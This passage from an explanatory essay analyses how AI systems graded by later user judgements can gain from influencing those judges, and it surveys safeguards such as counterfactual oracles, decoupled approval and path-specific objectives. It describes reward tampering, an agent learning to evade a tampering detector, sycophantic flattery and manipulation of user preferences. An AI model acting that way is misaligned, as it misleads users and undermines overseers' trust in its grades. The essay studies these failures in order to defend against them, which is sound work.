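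Evaluators delay grading so that they can learn more. Once the household sees its bills, it can apply the standards it already had to better information. Apart from outcome bias, this clearly improves the grade. The shopping study by Liang and colleagues tested little besides the effect of better information, because the researchers gave each customer a requirement before the conversation began.

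A change in wants is harder to assess. Suppose the heat pump scores 0.8 for comfort and −0.6 for savings. A household that gives comfort a weight of 0.2 and savings 0.8 grades the advice at −0.32. If the reply also led the household to care mainly about comfort, so that the weights swap, the grade rises to 0.52 with the same outcome. The grade is the same whether the household had never lived in a warm house and learned what it was missing, or the chatbot persuaded it to change its priorities.

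Attachment can raise a grade even when the user gets less out of the product. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial tracked how much participants liked the chatbot and how sad they felt when conversations ended. Over time, about 23 percent liked it less but felt sadder to leave it. The researchers roughly estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendlier version instead of a more distant one, one more person fell into this pattern. After the month, users of the friendlier versions were also more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. A single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind a month later. So a developer who asks long-term users whether they want more of the product is partly measuring a desire that the product created.

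### Scoring by earlier, current or later preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out what happens when an AI system can change the preferences that score it. Let $\theta$ stand for everything in a person's state of mind that affects how they evaluate the system, and $R_\theta(a)$ for the score that a person in that state gives to action $a$. If the system acts $T$ times, there are at least three ways to add up the scores:

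$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_{\theta_{\text{start}}}(a_t), \qquad U_{\text{current}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_{\theta_t}(a_t), \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_{\theta_{\text{end}}}(a_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's state of mind just before step $t$, and $\theta_{\text{end}}$ is their state after the last step.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist at once, and leaving him alone turns him back. Bob's two states of mind score the actions very differently:

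| Bob's state of mind | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob begins in his original state and the system acts three times:

| Preferences used for scoring | Always leave him alone | Always show them | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 | −300 | Leave him alone |
| Current | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Convert him |
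| Final | 30 | 300 | Convert him |

Scoring by current preferences counts Bob's objection once, at the first step, and two steps of enthusiasm then outweigh it. With only two steps in total, converting him would earn 0 and leaving him alone would earn 20. Scoring by final preferences never counts the objection, so even with a single step, converting him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 10.

A chatbot that answers once and gets its grade from the user a year later is like that single step. It has no later steps whose rewards training could ignore, so making training more short-sighted would not help. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to scoring by final preferences, because raters judge answers after reading them. When the grade comes a year later, the answer and whatever the user does because of it have more time to change the rater.

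Initial preferences can lock people in, even though they look safer. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, the best policy by that standard would be to keep him one. Initial preferences can also lead a system to change people for the worse. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy.

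Altogether, Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules:

| What scores each step | Bob, in his original state | Derek, not yet a poet |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | Leave him alone | Push him |
| Current preferences | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final preferences | Convert him | Push him, then stop at the last step |
| Current preferences, looking only one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him |
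| The preferences he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Push him |
| Current preferences, with any influence on preferences forbidden | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| One set of preferences that the designer picks | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Every reachable set of preferences, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

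If Derek's final preferences are the standard, the system in effect chooses which version of him judges it by stopping at the last step. Stopping makes him ambitious again, and he then approves of everything that came before.

The rule that forbids influence and the rule that requires every set of preferences to agree both work well for the two men, but they often permit only inaction. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this problem by keeping Bob's numbers and changing the story. Diana is tired and on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once energised she would want it every time. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her, yet both rules forbid it. Since the numbers are identical, no rule based only on them can allow the trainer to nudge Diana while forbidding influence on Bob.

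One could argue that Bob is better off converted if he really gets 100 from each conspiracy theory, but this assumes that his two states of mind use a common scale and that people report their scores accurately. If the true figure were 60, converting him would score only 20 over three steps, less than leaving him alone. Over four steps, converting him would again score higher, by 80 to 40. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for changes that can't be undone. If the changed person can reach a higher average score than the unchanged one, scoring by current preferences favours making the change once the horizon is long enough.

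In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose judging how preferences change over time instead of looking for the right moment. They want the changes to be coherent, grounded in evidence, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. These criteria would distinguish the household that discovered warmth from the one that fell for a sales pitch. But somebody still has to decide what people endorse on reflection, and Kanwal and Tran point out that asking about preferences helps form them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. The wording of a survey a year later could change a grade in the same way.

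### When later gladness justifies the earlier choice

Philosophers have long argued about whether later approval can justify a choice. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, sets out what the most natural argument for it requires:

1. If I make this choice, I will later prefer to have made it, and that preference will be reasonable.
2. If I will reasonably prefer something later, when I am no worse informed and no worse at evaluating, then I should prefer it now.
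3. So I should make this choice.

Harman accepts that the first premise is often true but rejects the second. A fourteen-year-old who has a baby will love her child, and it will be reasonable for her not to wish she had waited. She should still wait, because her life would go much better if she did. Her later preference is reasonable because she loves her child, but that love doesn't exist when she makes the choice. This is awkward for hindsight evaluation, because the later judge can be sane, honest and well informed and still be a poor guide to what she should have done.

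Comparing grades for different choices doesn't solve the problem either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and barely manages. If she has a fifth, everyone in the family will be considerably worse off, but she will love the child and find the thought of the child not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be glad, but more mildly, as people are when they have been prudent. A developer who collected both grades would reinforce the advice to have the baby.

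The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that these counterexamples all depend on love for a particular person, so the premise might hold everywhere else. Harman replies that once the general principle has failed, there is no reason to believe the restricted version. That seems too hasty for a developer, who needs a rule that works for heating advice and can make exceptions for cases involving babies. More usefully, Harman also says that later gladness is usually good evidence that a choice was right, although it doesn't make the choice right. The evidence fails if the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence or comes from attachment to someone, or if the person can no longer identify with who they would otherwise have become. For example, a household that never opened its bills has misleading evidence, and some users of companion chatbots may be glad because they are attached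 to the chatbot.

Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, casts doubt on the earlier judge as well. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what people care about, and that nobody can know what they are like without having them. People usually want to make such choices by what their future life will be like, but they can't, because they would need to know that in advance. In Paul's main example, Dracula offers to make you a vampire, and every friend who has accepted recommends it. Your friends know what being a vampire is like and you don't, but the bite may also have given them the tastes that they now enjoy satisfying.

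The best objection is that people can choose on grounds other than what a life will be like for them. Someone can emigrate for safety or take a job for the pay, and can look up how others fared. Paul agrees that such information matters, but denies that it can tell you what the life will be like for you. Most advice from a chatbot, such as which television to buy, doesn't involve choices that change a person's core values. For advice that does, Paul and Sunstein find in *As Judged by Themselves* (2025) that asking whether people are better off by their own judgement may give no single answer, because they might be happy either way. If two opposite replies would both score 0.9 a year later, comparing the scores gives a training algorithm no reason to favour either reply. Paul and Sunstein think that measures of welfare might settle some of these cases.

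People with adaptive preferences come to want only what they can get. *Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016; first published in 1983) starts from the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only satisfied wants count, keeping the grapes from the fox does it no harm. Elster holds that the fox dislikes the grapes because it expects to go without them, and that a preference produced by an exclusion can hardly justify that exclusion. A chatbot could produce such a preference by talking a user out of applying for a course. A year later, the user might no longer want the course and give the advice a high grade.

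Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, objects that many adaptive preferences are perfectly rational. He would use the person's own appraisal to tell the rational ones from the bad ones. Giving up an impossible ambition can be sensible, and Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, observes that few commentators would disregard adaptive preferences altogether. However, the fox stopped wanting the grapes without anyone persuading it, whereas a chatbot can influence what a user wants. If it did, it may also have shaped the user's appraisal of those wants, so Bruckner's test is least reliable in the cases where a developer most needs it.

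### Four candidates

A developer has four main candidates for judge. The comparison below is analysis and draws on the cases above.

| Judge | What the judge sees | What the AI could gain by influencing the judge | Where the judge fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user beforehand | Their own wishes before the advice, but not its results | Nothing in this grade, if the user sets the criteria before the conversation, but possibly higher grades in later rounds | Derek, who doesn't know that he would hate being a poet |
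| The user afterwards | The results as they lived through them | A higher grade through new wants, attachment or hidden bad news | Bob after his conversion |
| An outside assessor | The conversation and whatever records exist | A higher grade through persuasive text or altered records, repeated for every user the assessor grades | Advice that suits a family but offends the assessor's norms |
| A fixed measure, such as money or health | One quantity | A better reading, whether or not life improves | A well-paid job that leaves no time for family |

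Asking users beforehand is also a problem when they later change their minds for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order a burger and chips. Her earlier self would mark the assistant down for obeying the later request. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot whose client at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot followed that first opinion, it would entrench the patterns he came to therapy with. Asking him again every year may not help, because by then he may have settled into them.

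An outside assessor can catch flattery that the user enjoys. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are in the wrong. The community had voted that each of these posters was in the wrong, but the 11 language models tested told the poster they were not at fault in 51 percent of cases on average. The posters would be poor judges of those replies. In the live experiment, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right than people who talked to the other model. Still, the Reddit voters had heard only one side of each story, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the human answers they used probably reflect American norms.

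An AI can't flatter a fixed measure, and such measures sometimes contradict users' first impressions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people assigned to talk about their feelings found the chatbot more likeable in the first session than people assigned to talk about politics. After a month, their emotional health was worse by a tiny 0.06 standard deviations. But emotional health was measured by questionnaire, so the answers still came from users whom the chatbot had influenced. An electricity meter doesn't rely on users' answers, but it measures only electricity. Harman describes a choice between a lucrative job with eighty-hour weeks and a job that pays enough and leaves time for family. The first is better if judged by salary, but a person who took the second might have every reason to be glad.

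### People who never used the system

All four judges can overlook people who are affected by the advice but never asked for it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic model mentioned the other person in each quarrel less often and said less about their point of view, and its users became less willing to apologise. A year later, a user who feels vindicated may rate the advice highly, and a measure of the user's mood may also be favourable, but neither would reflect how the advice affected the friend who never got an apology.

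A user's grade can leave out harm to other people even when the user hasn't changed. Suppose a landlord asks the chatbot about heating and follows its rosy reply, and three tenants pay the bills. The landlord knows exactly what happened, wants what landlords wanted before, has no attachment to the chatbot, and grades the reply at 0.7. Each tenant would have given it −0.4. Training on the landlord's grade alone would reinforce the reply, even though the four grades add up to −0.5.

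The tenants have an advantage as judges because the chatbot never talked to them, so it couldn't flatter them or teach them new priorities, although it could still affect what they find out. But people outside the conversation are often hard to identify, and the other party to a quarrel is hardly impartial. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their framework could extend from one person's changing preferences to those of a group. A developer would then have to decide how much each person's score counts. Adding the landlord's and the tenants' scores also assumes a common scale, as adding the scores of Bob's two states of mind did.

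## Keeping the information while removing the incentive

Even a well-chosen judge may have to rely on evidence that the chatbot has affected. In the heat-pump example, the soothing reply tells the household not to open its bills. Its true value is 0.1, but after a year the household grades it 0.7, above the 0.5 it gives the frank reply. Researchers have proposed several ways to learn from later events without rewarding a model for controlling them. One test of each design is whether the soothing reply would still outscore the frank one. The answers here come from analysis, not experiments.

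### Grading only answers that nobody reads

An answer can't influence its own grade through its readers if it has none. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a question-answering system called a counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, an automatic device hides the system's answer from everyone, waits for the event, and rewards the system for accuracy. The rest of the time, the system gets nothing and its episode ends before anyone reads the answer. Its reward is

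$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the device hides the answer and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ is the answer, and $S$ is a proper score. No path leads from the answer through a reader to the reward, so the system does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

That prediction may be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. A company whose forecast was published earned 70 percent of what it otherwise would have, plus 60 percent of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 25 earned 32.5 after a published forecast of 25. The network's error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for published ones. The network learned only from hidden answers, so if the device hid one in a hundred, a hundred questions would yield one training example.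 *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids this waste by hiding answers only inside the system's model of the world, but the forecasts then depend on how good that model is.

Hiding answers works for forecasts because the event happens anyway, but advice has consequences only if somebody follows it. If the developer hides all three heat-pump replies, the household does what it would have done without them. Its bills are the same in each case, so the soothing and frank replies get the same grade. Training no longer rewards the trick about the bills, but it doesn't reward good advice about insulation either.

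Conditional forecasts come closer to advice. The developer could ask what the bills will be if the household installs a heat pump now and if it insulates first. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a stylised example in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast is that high Covid numbers are likely, and distancing always prevents them. Any single forecast is then wrong. Two forecasts, one assuming distancing and one assuming none, can both be right, because the forecast has no further effect once the action is fixed.

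*Joint Scoring Rules* warns that the forecaster can still influence which action people take. Suppose that insulating first would satisfy 70 percent of households, keeping the boiler would satisfy 5 percent, and each household picks the option with the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to insulation and an expected Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). If the forecaster instead gives insulation a 0 percent chance, the household keeps its boiler, so the false forecast is never tested and the accurate 5 percent forecast for the boiler scores about 0.05. The developer could remove this gain by choosing some households' options at random and scoring only the forecasts for those households, but few households would want their heating chosen at random.

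Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people act on the answer but makes the system choose it from a short list of options known or thought to be safe. To judge advice on which research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the recommended project and a random one, then rewarding the system for the difference. A list for the household might contain only "insulate first", "install now" and "keep the boiler". The chatbot could not give the soothing reply because it would have no way to mention the bills, but it could not explain anything else either.

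### Grading a different action from the one carried out

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) let the agent act freely but separate the action it takes from the action that is scored. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

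Suppose an agent is equally likely to work, which deserves a score of 1, or to press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor gives. Under ordinary training, pressing the button scores 10 and working scores 1. Under decoupled approval, the agent presses the button half the time whichever action it asks the supervisor about, so both scores rise by 5 on average. Working then scores 6 and pressing the button scores 5, so working correctly ranks higher. In general, tampering that raises every score equally cancels out.

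The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks recorded the agent's score, so the agent could tamper with the score by pushing the blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Myopic approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
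| Rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from myopic approval, which gave the agent no reason to seek out the blocks. The agent still tampered when it came across them on its way to the apples, and decoupling largely stopped that. The last two rows of the table above use the policy-gradient algorithm for decoupled approval and a Q-learning agent for the unaltered rewards. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering less, from 26 to 12 percent. The supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well people could judge actions that the agent never took.

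The cancellation fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only when the supervisor is asked about those same actions. The soothing reply is partly of this kind, because it hides the evidence against itself. Suppose the household follows one reply and grades another a year later. If it followed the frank reply, it has seen its bills and grades the soothing reply at its true value of 0.1. If it followed a soothing reply, it gives 0.7. When a fraction $p$ of the chatbot's replies are soothing, their average grade is

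$$0.1(1-p) + 0.7p = 0.1 + 0.6p .$$

If the frank reply always gets 0.5, the soothing one loses as long as it makes up less than two thirds of replies. Decoupling can therefore keep a rare trick from spreading but may entrench one that is already common. The calculation also assumes that a household can accurately grade advice it didn't follow, and avoiding the need for such judgments was much of the reason for using hindsight.

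### Giving no credit for effects along one path

Decoupling doesn't require the designer to know how an agent might tamper. Path-specific objectives do, but they can target the problem more precisely. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start by marking part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political views are an example. They then score each action $a$ as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action $\bar a$:

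$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big],$$

where $U$ is the ordinary total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the delicate part after the default action. The action can no longer raise its score by changing $Z$.

In the first experiment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. For the path-specific agent, the calculation keeps the person on the path whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. It responds to changes in the delicate state without trying to cause them.

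The second experiment used the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues, with users' interests as the delicate part. The path-specific versions slowed the drift in those interests with similar accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. They didn't stop the drift, because simulated users come to like whatever they see, and even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. Removing an incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that accidental influence rarely does harm.

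In the heat pump example, the developer would apply the label "delicate" to what the household notices and calculate each grade as if the household had received a neutral reply. After a neutral reply, the household would have opened its bills, so the soothing reply would get about 0.1 and score clearly lower than the frank one. A simple approximation is to show every household its bills before it grades the reply.

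The method depends on the designer identifying the right variable. If the chatbot also made the household fond of it, showing the bills wouldn't correct for that. The household's decisions can't be treated as delicate, because good advice works through them. Blocking what the household notices also means that a reply gets no credit for teaching the household to spot draughts. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure these path-specific effects, so the designer needs a causal model or further assumptions.

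In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) apply a related idea to language models, aiming for answers that change in response to evidence but not to pressure, phrasing or prestige. Their method uses the answer the model would give without the pressure as a reference for its actual answer. It worked in three families of models and carried over to a sycophancy benchmark, although its control over stated confidence was weaker. The method protects the model's answers from the user's influence, whereas in the heat-pump problem the model's answer influences the user who grades it.

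### Learning from past outcomes and freezing the result

A developer could also collect a few years of graded advice, train a predictor on it, and then stop updating the predictor. The predictor could grade new replies immediately, so the developer wouldn't have to wait a year for each grade. Nothing that a new reply causes can change its grade, so training no longer rewards plans that depend on how real events turn out. Zhu and colleagues built a mental health chatbot that works much like this.

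However, the predictor has learned from grades that earlier replies influenced. Suppose the records contain a thousand soothing replies with an average grade of 0.7 and a thousand frank ones with an average of 0.5. An accurate predictor gives new soothing replies 0.7, and training reinforces them immediately. The predictor already rewards replies that hide bills, so the new chatbot doesn't have to discover that trick itself. Freezing mainly protects against tricks that aren't in the records, provided that the predictor doesn't score them as good advice.

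The predictor also goes out of date, and retraining it lets one year's replies shape the next year's grades. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes strict rules for training on later outcomes. In its "consequence-invariant training", a predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and nobody may reward, rank or select it by what happens after its deployment. Later outcomes may only be added to the dataset for a subsequent training run. The paper also separates facts from claims. A meter reading would be recorded as a fact, while a household's report that it was satisfied would be recorded as a statement the predictor has to explain. A predictor trained this way could learn that households with unopened bills report satisfaction whatever the bills contain. If a developer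 then asked it about the bills instead of the household's opinion, the soothing reply would rank lower.

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R .$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error before training starts, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper predicts that both numbers will be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training never rewards that coordination directly. But nobody has measured either number, and the paper lists requirements for separating facts from claims without giving a working method. The bound is also little help with the soothing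 reply, because one bad sentence is enough to produce it and no coordination is needed.

### Using hindsight for audits and for choosing between models

A more cautious developer might keep later outcomes out of training and use them only to check the results. Auditors could visit a sample of households, find the unopened bills, and tell the graders to mark down any reply that discourages people from checking. The auditors' findings would then affect training through a rule that people understand. The soothing reply would score worse in the next round of training, though a subtler version might not. Auditors who looked only at recorded satisfaction would conclude that soothing replies were a success.

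Uesato and colleagues' experiments show why it can help to keep a check separate from training. They trained a network to detect tampering, and it caught all the tampering by an ordinary agent it hadn't seen before. But when they used it to penalise an agent during training, the agent learned to move blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a model, so that the model never trains against it.

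That protection weakens if the developer makes the decision repeatedly. Suppose the developer tests ten models each year and keeps the one with the highest recorded satisfaction. The share of soothing replies varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and satisfaction rises with that share and depends on nothing else. The best of ten is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so each choice raises the share by nearly 8 points. If each year's candidates vary around the last winner by the same amount, the share rises by about 38 points in five years, even though no training algorithm used a delayed grade.

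In practice, luck and other differences between the models would slow this down. Picking one model out of ten also conveys at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits about the outcomes, far less than training on thousands of graded replies can. But the selection pressure is always in the same direction, so Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing between saved versions of a predictor based on their errors after deployment.

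Rotating models between groups of users, as Krueger and colleagues did with their learners, helps only partly. With ten learners and selection after every step, the unwanted far-sighted behaviour still appeared up to 20 percent of the time. Rotation also wouldn't affect the soothing reply, which gets its high grade from a single household.

### Capping the grading horizon

The simplest restriction is a date after which nothing can change a grade. Discounting later effects is a weaker restriction. At a discount factor of 0.9 per month, an effect three years away still keeps about 2 percent of its weight, so a large enough effect could affect the grade.

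The soothing reply wins with a twelve-month cap but loses with a fifteen-month cap, because the supplier asks for the missing money in the fourteenth month. A cap shorter than twelve months would be no better, because the household would know even less about its bills.

A cap is also less strict for a system that keeps acting. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if an agent's training counts a few future steps, rewards beyond the limit can still affect it indirectly. Suppose a chatbot talks to a household in January and June, and the developer has the household grade each conversation six months later. Training shapes the June conversation to produce good results in December. If the June conversation also changes how the household grades the January one in July, then training aimed at December has affected the January conversation's grade, even though December is past its six-month limit.

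| Design | What can no longer raise the grade | Does the soothing reply still beat the frank one? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade only hidden answers | Effects on readers | No, they tie | Can't reward good advice |
| Grade a reply the household didn't follow | Tampering that raises all grades equally | Only if soothing replies are already common | The household must judge advice it never tried |
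| Block the path through what the household notices | Hiding the bills | No | The designer must know which path to block |
| Freeze a predictor | The new reply's own consequences | Yes, if the old records reward the trick | The predictor goes out of date |
| Use outcomes only for audits | Any later event, until someone acts on the audit | No, if auditors see the bills and correct the graders | Subtler tricks survive |
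| Cap the horizon at a year | Events after a year | Yes | Late harm goes unseen |

Some of these designs make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, a developer could show households their bills, collect grades for fifteen months, train a predictor on the results, and then freeze it. The predictor would learn to score soothing replies at about 0.1, but it would still reward any trick that the bills don't expose.

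### Testing a trained model for the unwanted incentive

With any of these designs, the trained model may not behave as expected from the diagram. A developer can test this by training two copies of the model that differ only in whether they can influence the grade by the suspected route. For the heat pump, the first copy's households would see their bills before grading and the second copy's wouldn't. If only the second copy learned to discourage people from checking, that route would be the likely cause. Farquhar and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a language model, comparing ordinary and myopic training on the same rewards.

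A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the ability or the time to learn to exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore recommend very simple test environments, where any learner that can respond to the incentive should do so. In their more complicated news service, selecting the best recommenders produced extra drift in users' interests only once accuracy passed 60 percent, so a developer who tested only weaker recommenders would have missed it.

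The second test keeps the trained model fixed and changes one fact in its input. In their loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the applicant's nationality. For a Welsh applicant with an income of \$61,468 and expenses of \$61,113, the model's summary described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. For an otherwise identical English applicant, the summary warned of very little disposable income. Neither summary mentioned nationality, so the bias would have been hard to detect from either one alone.

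*Instrumental Choices* (2026) uses the same principle to test language-model agents in simulated workplaces. The rules permit a certain action in two versions of a task, but the action helps the agent in only one. If agents take it more often when it helps, its usefulness must be part of the reason. A developer could similarly tell the chatbot that one household pays a fixed monthly amount and that another can't avoid seeing the cost because it has a meter display in the kitchen. If the chatbot advised only the first household to ignore its bills, the advice would look like a means to a better grade. If it gave both households that advice, it would look more like a habit, though a habit could do just as much harm.

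The third test compares recorded outcomes with independent measurements. If the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 0.5, checking the meters of 25 households gives an estimate of the average gap with a standard error of 0.1. That is precise enough to detect the soothing reply's gap of 0.6, but reliably detecting a gap of 0.05 would take almost 800 households. As with any stand-in measure, the developer should repeat the comparison as training continues.

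This test doesn't work for forecasts that bring about their own success, because those forecasts turn out to be correct. To detect this influence, a developer would have to withhold some forecasts at random and compare the outcomes. For Armstrong and O'Rourke's most profitable company, profit would be 25 when nobody saw the forecast and 32.5 when everybody did.
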